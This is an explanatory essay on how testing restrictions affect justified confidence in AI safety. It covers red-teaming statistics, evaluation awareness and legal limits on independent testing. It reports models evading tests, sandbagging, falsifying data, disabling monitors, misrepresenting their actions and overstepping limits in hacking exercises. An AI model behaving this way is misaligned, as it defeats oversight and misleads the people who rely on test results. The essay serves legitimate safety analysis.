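# Do restrictions on testing AI systems undermine confidence in their safety?

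## Testing, confidence and the argument against restrictions

Under the criminal law in November 2025, a British developer who tested whether an image model would produce sexual images of children risked committing the crime of making them. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards had failed, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), a paper for Parliament on new clauses in a crime bill.

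Companies and regulators rely largely on tests to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release. Contracts, criminal statutes, company secrecy, government decisions and the danger of some tests limit what testers can do. Given these limits, does anyone have good enough grounds to believe that a system works as intended? A restriction here means any rule, contract, refusal or practical limit that stops a test, narrows it or hides its result.

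### What counts as a test, and who runs it

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, scored against a stated measure. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot several hundred questions about laboratory technique and count the correct answers. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its makers learn of weaknesses before someone else exploits them. A red team adapts to the system's responses, for example by rewording a harmful request that a chatbot has refused. Sometimes a small change is enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which rephrasing a request in the past tense got around a model's safety training.

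Usage varies, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts red-teaming as one method of evaluation. Distinguishing red-teaming from evaluation is more useful for thinking about restrictions, because a rule can forbid improvised attacks on a product and still allow anyone to run a fixed set of questions.

An audit goes further than testing. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI audit as a systematic assessment of a system, its development or use, and the relevant evidence, against specified criteria. Tests yield observations, and the auditor judges whether they are enough to support a particular claim. Suppose the claim is that an image classifier stays above a minimum accuracy when a given amount of random noise is added to its images. A tester adds the noise and counts the errors.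 The auditor must decide whether the count supports the claim, and must also state what the test did not cover, such as fog, blur or a change of lighting.

All this work aims to provide assurance, which is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the supporting evidence and argument. A developer may write a safety case, a document that presents the argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

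Developers do much of the testing themselves, with large advantages. They know what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Hired evaluators are outside firms or nonprofits that test by agreement with the developer, usually under a contract that sets how much time and access they get and what they may publish. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models for the state. Independent researchers, at universities or on their own, often have only the access that a company sells to any customer, which the company can withdraw.

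A country can take part in a test without controlling it. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), researchers from Kenya's government institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. Kenya may still have been able to repeat the work alone, but Adan and colleagues have this kind of dependence in mind when they define an independent evaluation. By their definition, evaluators must be able to choose and interpret their methods and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers. They must also be able to run the tests again, and to keep doing so over time.

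### Why developers test a network at all

A large neural network acquires its behaviour through training, whereas a programmer writes a payroll program line by line and other programmers can read what it should do. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. After enough adjustments, the network responds to patterns that no engineer chose.

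The developer can still read the code, but it describes how the network computes and learns, and hardly anything about how the network will respond to a given request. The response depends on billions or trillions of weights, and each piece of learned information is spread across many of them. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that the tools for looking inside the network need large simplifying assumptions and can mislead when people use them badly.

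Developers also can't predict how a system will behave from what they intended it to do. Training improves performance on a measurable task, such as guessing the next word in a text, which overlaps only partly with giving accurate and helpful answers. Safeguards that developers add afterwards may work in English but fail in a language that was rare in the training data. Testers therefore run the system to see how it behaves.

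Payroll programs need testing too, but a payroll firm also has evidence from the code itself, and makers of other safety-critical products often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Because there is less other evidence of an AI system's safety, losing a test does more to weaken confidence in it. This accounts for much of the appeal of the case against restrictions.

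### Safety, felt confidence and warranted confidence

Arguments about testing often run together three things that can move separately:

- How safe a system is. This is a fact about the system and the way people use it, whether or not anyone knows it.
- How confident people feel. A familiar brand or a strict-sounding law can raise this without telling anyone anything about the system.
- How much confidence the available evidence warrants. This depends on what testers and others have found out, and on how hard they looked.

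Suppose a company finishes an image model on Monday and plans to spend the week trying to make it produce illegal pictures. On Tuesday a ban on such attempts takes effect, and the company cancels the work. The model has not changed, so it is as safe as it was on Monday. Suppose too that it would have withstood the whole week of attacks. Without the ban, the company would have had a record of several thousand failed attacks by Friday, which would have justified more confidence in the model's safety. Instead, it still has only Monday's evidence, though the staff may feel no less confident because they have heard no bad news.

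The example depends on the model being good. If the model had been bad, tests would have exposed its faults and rightly lowered warranted confidence, but the ban would have prevented this. Restrictions therefore keep warranted confidence from adjusting to what tests would have shown, which is slightly different from always lowering it. Without tests or some other way to tell a good model from a bad one, a company cannot justify high confidence in either.

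Evidence from earlier tests goes out of date, as Owotogbe and colleagues note, when the model, the incoming data or the conditions of use change. If a ban starts today, last year's tests will therefore become less useful with each new version of the product.

A legislature may reasonably think the ban is worth a loss of evidence, because it may prevent abusive images from being made or a dangerous method from spreading. The argument that follows is about how restrictions affect warranted confidence, and someone could accept all of it and still vote for the ban.

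### The argument in four premises

1. Only adequate evidence warrants confidence that an AI system is safe.
2. For present AI systems, testing supplies evidence of a kind that such confidence needs.
3. Restrictions remove or weaken this evidence.
4. Nothing else makes up the loss.

The conclusion is that, where restrictions apply, nobody has warranted confidence that the system is safe.

Restrictions can weaken the evidence that a system is safe and still leave enough of it to justify confidence. A contract that cuts an evaluator's time from six weeks to five, for example, weakens the evidence but probably does no great harm. The strong conclusion, that nobody has adequate grounds for confidence, follows only if premise 4 means that all the remaining evidence, from tests and every other source, is inadequate. The milder conclusion, that restrictions leave people with weaker grounds than they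 could have had, needs much less support. It is also much less alarming, and people who defend it sometimes write as though they had shown the strong one.

Hardly anyone denies premise 1 outright, but people disagree about what "adequate" means. A system that helps to run a power station needs stronger evidence than a recipe assistant, and there is no agreed scale for deciding how much stronger. Companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, according to Bengio and colleagues, and there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A critic can also object that most justified confidence rests on somebody's word, since airline passengers do not read test reports. But somebody has to have read them, and the premise still holds if it allows the evidence to be held by an inspector whom others have reason to trust.

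People who doubt the value of tests can challenge Premise 2. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models that researchers had retrained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet these models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. If tests reveal so little, restricting them loses little evidence. But this defence of the restrictions concedes that confidence was weak to begin with, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to call present systems safe. Another critic could say that analysing a system's design makes running it unnecessary. For large networks this is still only a hope, because researchers can't yet learn much from the weights.

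An obvious objection to premise 3 is that a restriction can limit one party's evidence without limiting another's. A rule that bars outsiders from testing a system doesn't change the developer's own results. The developer's confidence may then be justified even though the regulator's is not, which would make "nobody" in the conclusion false. A critic could also argue that a forbidden test would have revealed little, or that a similar lawful test reveals nearly as much. Those claims have to be judged test by test.

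Premise 4 is the boldest of the four because it denies something about every other source of evidence. The image model from the opening case gives a reason to doubt it. Researchers have found that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous abilities, and Bengio and colleagues list the generation of child sexual abuse material among them. A developer who could show what the training data included and excluded would have some reason to trust the model without producing any illegal images. The strength of that reason is open to question, and outsiders can seldom check the data because companies usually disclose little about it.

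Experience in use is another possible source of confidence. One medical study covered more than 300,000 real interactions and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong benchmark scores. Use can therefore reveal failures that tests miss, but only once people are relying on the system.

Most of the dispute is over premises 3 and 4, which may be true of one restriction and false of another. The argument can succeed against a ban on one kind of test but fail against a secrecy clause in a contract, so it helps to sort restrictions by what they limit.

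### What a restriction can limit

Some restrictions limit who may test. Terms of service, account closures and threats of legal action do this directly, and the price of computing does it as a side effect. Clauses that let evaluators test but not publish belong in the same group, because they determine who holds the evidence. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed their own evaluations but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access had at most partial independence.

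Other restrictions limit what content a test may produce. The clearest case is the British law on abuse images, which applied to developers as well as everyone else. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has since let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Where ministers use that power, the restriction depends partly on who is testing.

A restriction can also limit how much of a system the tester may examine. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the tester examine the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer, and often allows the tester to retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers information and resources beyond the model itself, such as code, documents, training data, the company's own test results and sometimes its staff.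 Equally skilled evaluators asking the same question can end up with very different evidence depending on their access.

Some restrictions limit the conditions under which a test may run, such as its length, the tools available, and whether it takes place on the open internet or in a sealed environment. These limits often exist because the test itself is dangerous. To find out whether a model can help with a weapon, a tester may have to ask it to do part of that work. A tester who runs a milder version instead has to estimate how far the result applies to real weapon work.

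Limits on who may test a system and how deeply they may examine it mainly affect outsiders, because the developer already has the weights and records. Content bans and dangerous test conditions also constrain the developer, so the missing evidence may not exist anywhere.

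## What a test result can and cannot show

How much is lost by forbidding a test depends on what the test would have shown. If a tester asks a chatbot for a nerve-agent recipe and gets a workable one, and a colleague repeats the request with the same result, they know that the chatbot can supply such a recipe, however often it later refuses. If the chatbot instead refuses 520 such requests in a row, they have learned only that it does not comply very often. It might still comply with the 521st, perhaps because of a small change in wording.

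A null result, in which the harmful behaviour being tested for does not appear, can put an upper limit on how often that behaviour occurs, but it can't show that the behaviour never occurs. A larger test with a null result gives a lower limit.

### The rule of three

Let p be the harm rate, the probability that any one prompt draws a harmful output. Assume for now that the prompts are independent, so that the result on one does not change the chances on another. The model then passes one prompt with probability 1 − p and all n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model with a harm rate of 1%, the chance of passing 520 prompts is 0.99⁵²⁰, or about half of one percent. A tester who sees no harmful output in 520 prompts can therefore reasonably rule out a harm rate of 1%.

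The highest rate that the tester cannot rule out is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05, the customary 5% allowance for luck. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It is almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the shortcut is called the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the exact upper bound is 0.57%, or one harmful output in 174.

Suppose a usage quota stops the tester after 100 prompts. The bound rises to about 3%. The model with a 1% harm rate, which had almost no chance of passing the full test, has a 37% chance of passing the short one.

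The true failure rate may be zero, because 0.57% is an upper bound, not an estimate. The test can't reliably distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in 2,000 prompts. But a rate of 0.57% would be a problem for a popular product, because a million requests like those in the test would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

### How far a clean result should move belief

A regulator can't tell from the bound alone how far to change her mind. She also needs to know how probable the same clean run would have been if the system were acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the system is acceptable.

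The likelihood ratio of a clean run, meaning n prompts with no harmful response, is [(1 − u) / (1 − a)]ⁿ, where u is the harm rate of an unsafe model and a is the rate of an acceptable one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this ratio for an acceptable model with half the harm rate of an unsafe one. With u = 1%, a = 0.5% and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the ratio is 0.073. A regulator who began at even odds should then put the probability that the model is unsafe at about 7%. With only 100 prompts, the ratio is 0.60 and the probability is about 38%.

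The same test does far worse on rarer harms.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it passes 100 prompts | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio of a clean run of 520 | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

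Kaur looked at eight widely used test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model produced no harmful outputs on several of them, that would be good evidence that its harm rate is below about 1%. But the suites are far too small to reliably detect a rate of one in 10,000, so a developer's report that "no harmful outputs were observed" is very weak evidence against harm that rare.

These figures assume that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unacceptable one, and a 1% rate is fairly hard to distinguish from a 0.5% rate. If "acceptable" instead means that the harm practically never happens, the likelihood ratio is (1 − u)ⁿ and the tester needs about half as many prompts. That is 230 at a rate of one in 100 but about 23,000 at one in 10,000, so Kaur's conclusion about rare harms still holds. Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. To have an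 80% chance of detecting that a new model has half its predecessor's 1% harm rate, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur also gives a harm rate below which testers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, that rate is about one in 72,000, because below it a clean run can't halve the odds. The budget is an assumption, and a tester with more money could lower the threshold. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the threshold, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

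A single failure in a large test can be evidence that a model's failure rate is low. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs, and one with half that rate two or three. Exactly one harmful output is only 0.15 times as likely from the first model as from the second. But it still proves that the model can do the harmful thing. The rate matters most if the harm is a rude reply. If the harm is a complete recipe for a nerve agent, the developer should care much more about whether the model can produce it at all, because even one may be too many.

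### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

A fixed list of prompts is a weak way to look for a rare failure, and a skilled red team may do much better. To allow for this, Kaur replaces the model's harm rate with the rate at which a given test procedure finds harm. Suppose a red team's campaigns succeed against unsafe models 90% of the time and against acceptable models 10% of the time. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. For a harm with a rate of one in 1,000, a tester would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to cut the odds by as much.

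Now take a red team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. This might happen if it counts any mention of a poison as a failure, because a good chatbot mentions poisons when it gives first-aid advice. Five failed campaigns in a row give a likelihood ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the more discriminating team. If the two success rates were equal, a failed campaign would carry no evidence at all, however impressive the attackers' record. (The percentages are Kaur's illustrations. Nobody has measured them for a real red team.)

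Developers often report attack success rates, the share of attacks that work, but these don't show how often attacks work against acceptable models. The rates can also mean different things in different studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that one team may score a single attempt at each request while another makes many attempts and scores the best. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each independent try has a 92% chance of working at least once in fifty. One model could therefore produce both figures, so it would be a mistake to read them as showing that one model is safer than another.

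The scoring rule also affects the result, because a grader who counts partly harmful answers will record a higher harm rate from the same model. Kaur sees this as an opportunity, since a more sensitive rule can allow a test of practical size to measure a rare harm. For example, a tester might count the first useful steps towards a weapon as well as complete instructions. The tester would then have to show that models that give fewer partial answers also give fewer complete ones.

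#### Counting trials honestly

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template by changing a few words. If a model refuses one, it will probably refuse the rest, so the tester learns less from the tenth variant than from the first. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within the family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to nearly 2%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but more exact methods also raise the bound.

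A test result can also mislead by counting the wrong unit. Anthropic reported in the model card for its AI system Claude 2 that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but it counted the prompts that drew harmful responses rather than the responses themselves. As Kaur notes, readers therefore can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

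In an adaptive attack, the tester chooses each message based on the last reply, so a hundred messages sent this way make up one trial. A second independent trial requires another tester to start over without the first tester's notes. A contract that allows thousands of messages but only a few days may therefore permit very few independent trials.

#### Trying the test on a known bad case

Before trusting a negative result from a test kit, a medical laboratory tries the kit on a sample it knows is infected. AI testers need a similar positive control, a reference model they know has the dangerous ability or tendency they are testing for. If their test misses it in the reference model, a negative result on a new model means little. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but hardly ever report how often their tests catch them. The false-alarm rate on acceptable models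 is even harder to estimate, because testers first need a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

Outside testers usually depend on the developer for a positive control. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it gave the biosecurity group SecureBio a version without biological safeguards, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Such a version can serve as a control for a test of refusals because it shows how the model answers without those safeguards. Testers with only an ordinary customer account have no such version to compare refusals with.

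#### Whether the prompts resemble real use

A bound from a test covers only the kind of prompt used in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. A model could refuse every benchmark prompt and still give dangerous answers to requests that real users phrase differently.

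Those users were mostly doing ordinary tasks, but the benchmark designers wanted to imitate attackers. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to find out whether the designers succeeded, and Kaur knows of no public one.

### Older results from flight software

Civil aviation commonly aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In a 1993 paper on life-critical software, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical testing could not feasibly demonstrate such reliability. By the rule of three, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that software meets this target. That would take some 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

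Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by estimating a program's future reliability from its record of success. Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and engineers with no strong prior view of its failure rate treated all rates as equally likely at the start. The chance that it survives another s hours is then t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To claim an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the engineers need a billion hours without failure, unless they have strong evidence from somewhere other than testing. Littlewood and Strigini examined other sources of evidence, including experience with similar programs, and did not think any of them could support such a claim.

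Engineers had hoped to avoid the problem by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are unrelated, they fail together once in a million. But programmers working separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult case. Butler and Finelli argued that showing the failures to be unrelated would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to save. AI developers face the same difficulty when they put a filter in front of a model that already refuses harmful requests. If the same disguised wording gets a request past both, the filter adds little protection against that request.

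AI testers have an advantage in speed. A flight computer needs an hour to accumulate an hour of flight, but an AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and many tasks take only minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a test on 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI staff. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn, had the new model produce that turn, and used another model to imitate the software tools the new model called. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

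The monitor raised no flags in its most severe category, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, this puts the rate below about one in 18,000 tasks, a far tighter bound than any of the public suites could give. The bound assumes that the tasks were independent and that the monitor would have caught every such plan. OpenAI had at least checked the monitor on made-up cases, a form of positive control. If staff gave the model a million tasks of this kind, the bound would still allow about 55 such plans.

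### When the model recognises the test

Unlike flight software, an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, encountered it while trying to train deceptive behaviour out of models.

The study used o3 and o4-mini, two models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They then taught the models written rules against such behaviour and trained them to reason about those rules before acting. To test whether the training carried over to new situations, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, which other researchers had built by different methods. OpenAI's *Detecting and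 reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Covert actions fell thirtyfold, but the models had also become more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and this recognition could have caused some of the drop. A correlation between the two would not have shown that it did, because models may find it easiest to recognise the tests in which few models misbehave anyway. So the researchers edited the models' chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they inserted it.

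The intervention is good evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, at least when the model states that awareness. It does not show how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. OpenAI also tried the training on conversations that resembled real use of its products, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The company measured this differently and warns against a direct comparison, but it names test awareness as one possible reason for the smaller improvement. Ordinary training for ability also increased awareness, so developers can't avoid the problem just by leaving out the training against deception.

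#### The figures from autumn 2026

Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception and sabotage over three days before its release. The model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at high effort. Apollo saw little misbehaviour. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement if the runs are treated as independent trials. However, OpenAI reports that Apollo believes low rates like these are not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, because the model recognised the tests so often and the evaluators had so little time.

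GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested less often in the simulation on past coding tasks, but its rate of 9.6% was still well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness, and GPT-6 Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it harder to attribute the improvement to voiced awareness, but it can't rule out awareness that did not appear in the model's reasoning.

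OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Mowshowitz suspects that the newer model also deliberately underperformed on some tests of biological knowledge, which would mean that those tests understated a dangerous ability. This is a guess based on mixed scores, as some outside evaluators found improvement and others found decline.

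A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 isolates the effect more clearly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs without the line to 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made hardly any difference, with cheating going from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Even so, it is hard to attribute such a large drop to the task, which was the same in both cases.

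#### Reading awareness from the chain of thought

Testers usually count a model as aware of being tested when its chain of thought mentions the test, and they often use another model to check for this. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the automated judge's labels matched those of human readers on 47 of 50 samples. The judge did less well at detecting whether a model had recognised the purpose of the evaluation, and human readers confirmed only 14 of the 18 cases it flagged.

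Outputs in which a model doesn't mention being tested are harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models whose weights anyone can download voiced no awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of their outputs on one set of test prompts. The models may have seldom recognised the test, or they may have recognised it without saying so. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. For a model like that, the share of outputs with voiced awareness probably understates how often it recognises a test.

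#### What awareness does to the arithmetic

The red team described earlier catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. If an unsafe model recognises half of the campaigns, at random, and behaves perfectly during those, the catch rate falls to 45%. A campaign that finds nothing wrong then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.6, instead of nine. The red team can make up some of the loss by running more campaigns.

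More campaigns won't help if the model recognises the whole series. Suppose there is a one in five chance that an unsafe model would recognise every test in the programme and pass them all. Then the probability of a clean record from an unsafe model is at least 20%, and the likelihood ratio can't drop below 0.2. However many tests the evaluators run, clean results can cut the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of five. A positive control may not reveal the problem, because a reference model that doesn't hide its behaviour will make the tests look better at detecting unsafe models than they are.

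A model's awareness that it is being tested could also make it look more dangerous than it is. In another test of GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute set it difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 once the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. It often considered that the network might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the result would overstate the danger. The institute could not yet tell how much this suspicion influenced the model, and was running further experiments.

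OpenAI has since found a case where models behaved worse in tests than in real use. Some models often reason about how someone will grade or monitor them, which OpenAI calls metagaming. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that these models heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production. So awareness of being tested can make the measured rate too high or too low, but testers may still be able to tell which of two models behaves better.

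The results are mixed for premise 2, the claim that testing supplies evidence needed for confidence. Tests can justify a good deal of confidence that a common failure is absent, if the procedure distinguishes good models from bad ones and the model does not recognise the test. They can't justify as much confidence that a very rare failure is absent.

### Tests that find faults without proving safety

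For certification, it is a good objection that restricting uninformative tests loses little evidence. If a harm has a rate of one in 10,000, cutting a test from 520 prompts to 100 changes the likelihood ratio of a clean result from 0.97 to 0.995, a difference that hardly matters.

But testers also run tests to find faults, and the same cut can greatly reduce their chance of finding one. If a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a run of 520 prompts has a 41% chance of exposing the failure, while a run of 100 has less than a 10% chance. A developer who finds the failure can repair the model, add a safeguard or cancel the release, and needs no proof of safety to do any of these.

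One of SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra asked for help in evading biological screening. An early version of the model rarely refused when OpenAI had switched off the separate filters around it, although versions with the full safeguards refused every time. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings to OpenAI on October 30, four days after receiving access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, and released the model on November 17. The final result showed that the model's own refusals, which had been nearly absent, now worked on the requests in the test, but it did not show that the model would refuse every such request.

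Tests can also stop a release. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company had planned to release the model in October. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, internal tests showed that the model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions did, and that it used outside tools without asking permission.

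Bad results can also correct a developer's general view of its models. Anthropic had assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low", but changed this to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If a rule had prevented those evaluations, the company might have kept the "very low" rating.

The objection still partly holds for weak tests of very rare harms. If a model fails on one prompt in 10,000, the full set of 520 prompts has only a 5% chance of producing a failure, and 100 prompts have a 1% chance. Banning testers from sending a few hundred more variants of an old template to a model that has probably learned to recognise it would lose very little evidence about safety. Banning a skilled red team would lose more, because its members look for the wording that makes a rare failure common.

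## Restrictions on who may test

A student testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb has to ask it for the instructions. The company's rules ban that request no matter who makes it, so the student risks losing their account. Government testers seldom have this problem, but they depend on the company to give them a model before release, and another government can ask the company to delay giving it to them. In both cases, the company can still run its own tests.

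### Contract, computer-misuse law and copyright

An AI company's usage policy usually prohibits customers from making many requests that are legal. The terms of service bind every customer to the policy, and the company can enforce it by closing accounts or suing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of leading companies prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws.

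Researchers are more likely to lose an account than to be sued, but losing an account can be serious. Anyone can use a search engine without an account, but the prominent AI models required one, and outsiders can't see a model's responses to other people. A researcher who loses an account over one project also can't use it for other projects that need the model. Reid Southen, a film artist and one of the paper's authors, lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it would reproduce frames from well-known films.

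The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law on computer misuse, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has, and lets victims sue. Companies used to argue that anyone who broke a website's terms was there without authorisation. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who searched a database for a forbidden purpose had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a researcher who types a forbidden prompt into their own account probably commits no crime under the Act. Someone who opens a new account after a ban is in a weaker position, because the company has withdrawn its permission. The Court left open whether breaking a limit that appears only in a contract can ever violate the Act.

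In 2022 the Justice Department adopted guidelines under which "good-faith security research should not be charged". The guidelines define this as testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, where the tester uses the findings mainly to promote security or safety. This protects researchers from federal prosecutors who follow the guidelines, but not from a company's civil suit. It is also unclear how far the definition covers tests for racist answers or bad medical advice, which are hardly security flaws.

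Copyright law adds a further risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, which can include software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and security researchers already had one. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another to cover studies of bias and other untrustworthy behaviour in AI. The Justice Department supported the idea, but the Copyright Office advised against it and the Librarian refused. The Office reasoned mainly that the researchers' difficulties came from companies controlling their own platforms through account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not change. If the Office was right, copyright is a smaller obstacle than the researchers feared, but they still have no exemption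 for this work to rely on if a company disagrees.

### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from account bans, lawsuits or prosecution. Longpre and colleagues compared companies' policies and drew on their own and their peers' experience of testing AI systems. Some researchers had lost accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Others avoided the more offensive or dangerous attacks, for example by testing text when images might have been more revealing. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. The researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its access programmes. These observations came from informal discussions, so they show how restrictions can distort research but not how often this happens.

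The paper proposed two commitments for companies, and an open letter with more than 100 signatories supported them. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. A company that did not want to decide who counted as a researcher could leave this to universities or nonprofits, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. University vetting would probably favour people who already have a university post. Anyone could appeal, but a researcher might wait weeks to regain their account.

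Terms that keep outsiders from testing a model reduce the public's confidence most directly, because the public then has to rely on the company's own tests. They can also reduce the confidence the company itself is entitled to, because it may never learn what outsiders would have found. For example, outside researchers found that customers could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it through the company's own service.

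### What has changed since 2024

HackerOne, a company that runs programmes through which outsiders report security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it and to waive conflicting terms of service. The safe harbour is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal and covers more than research on security flaws. Adoption is voluntary, and the protection applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

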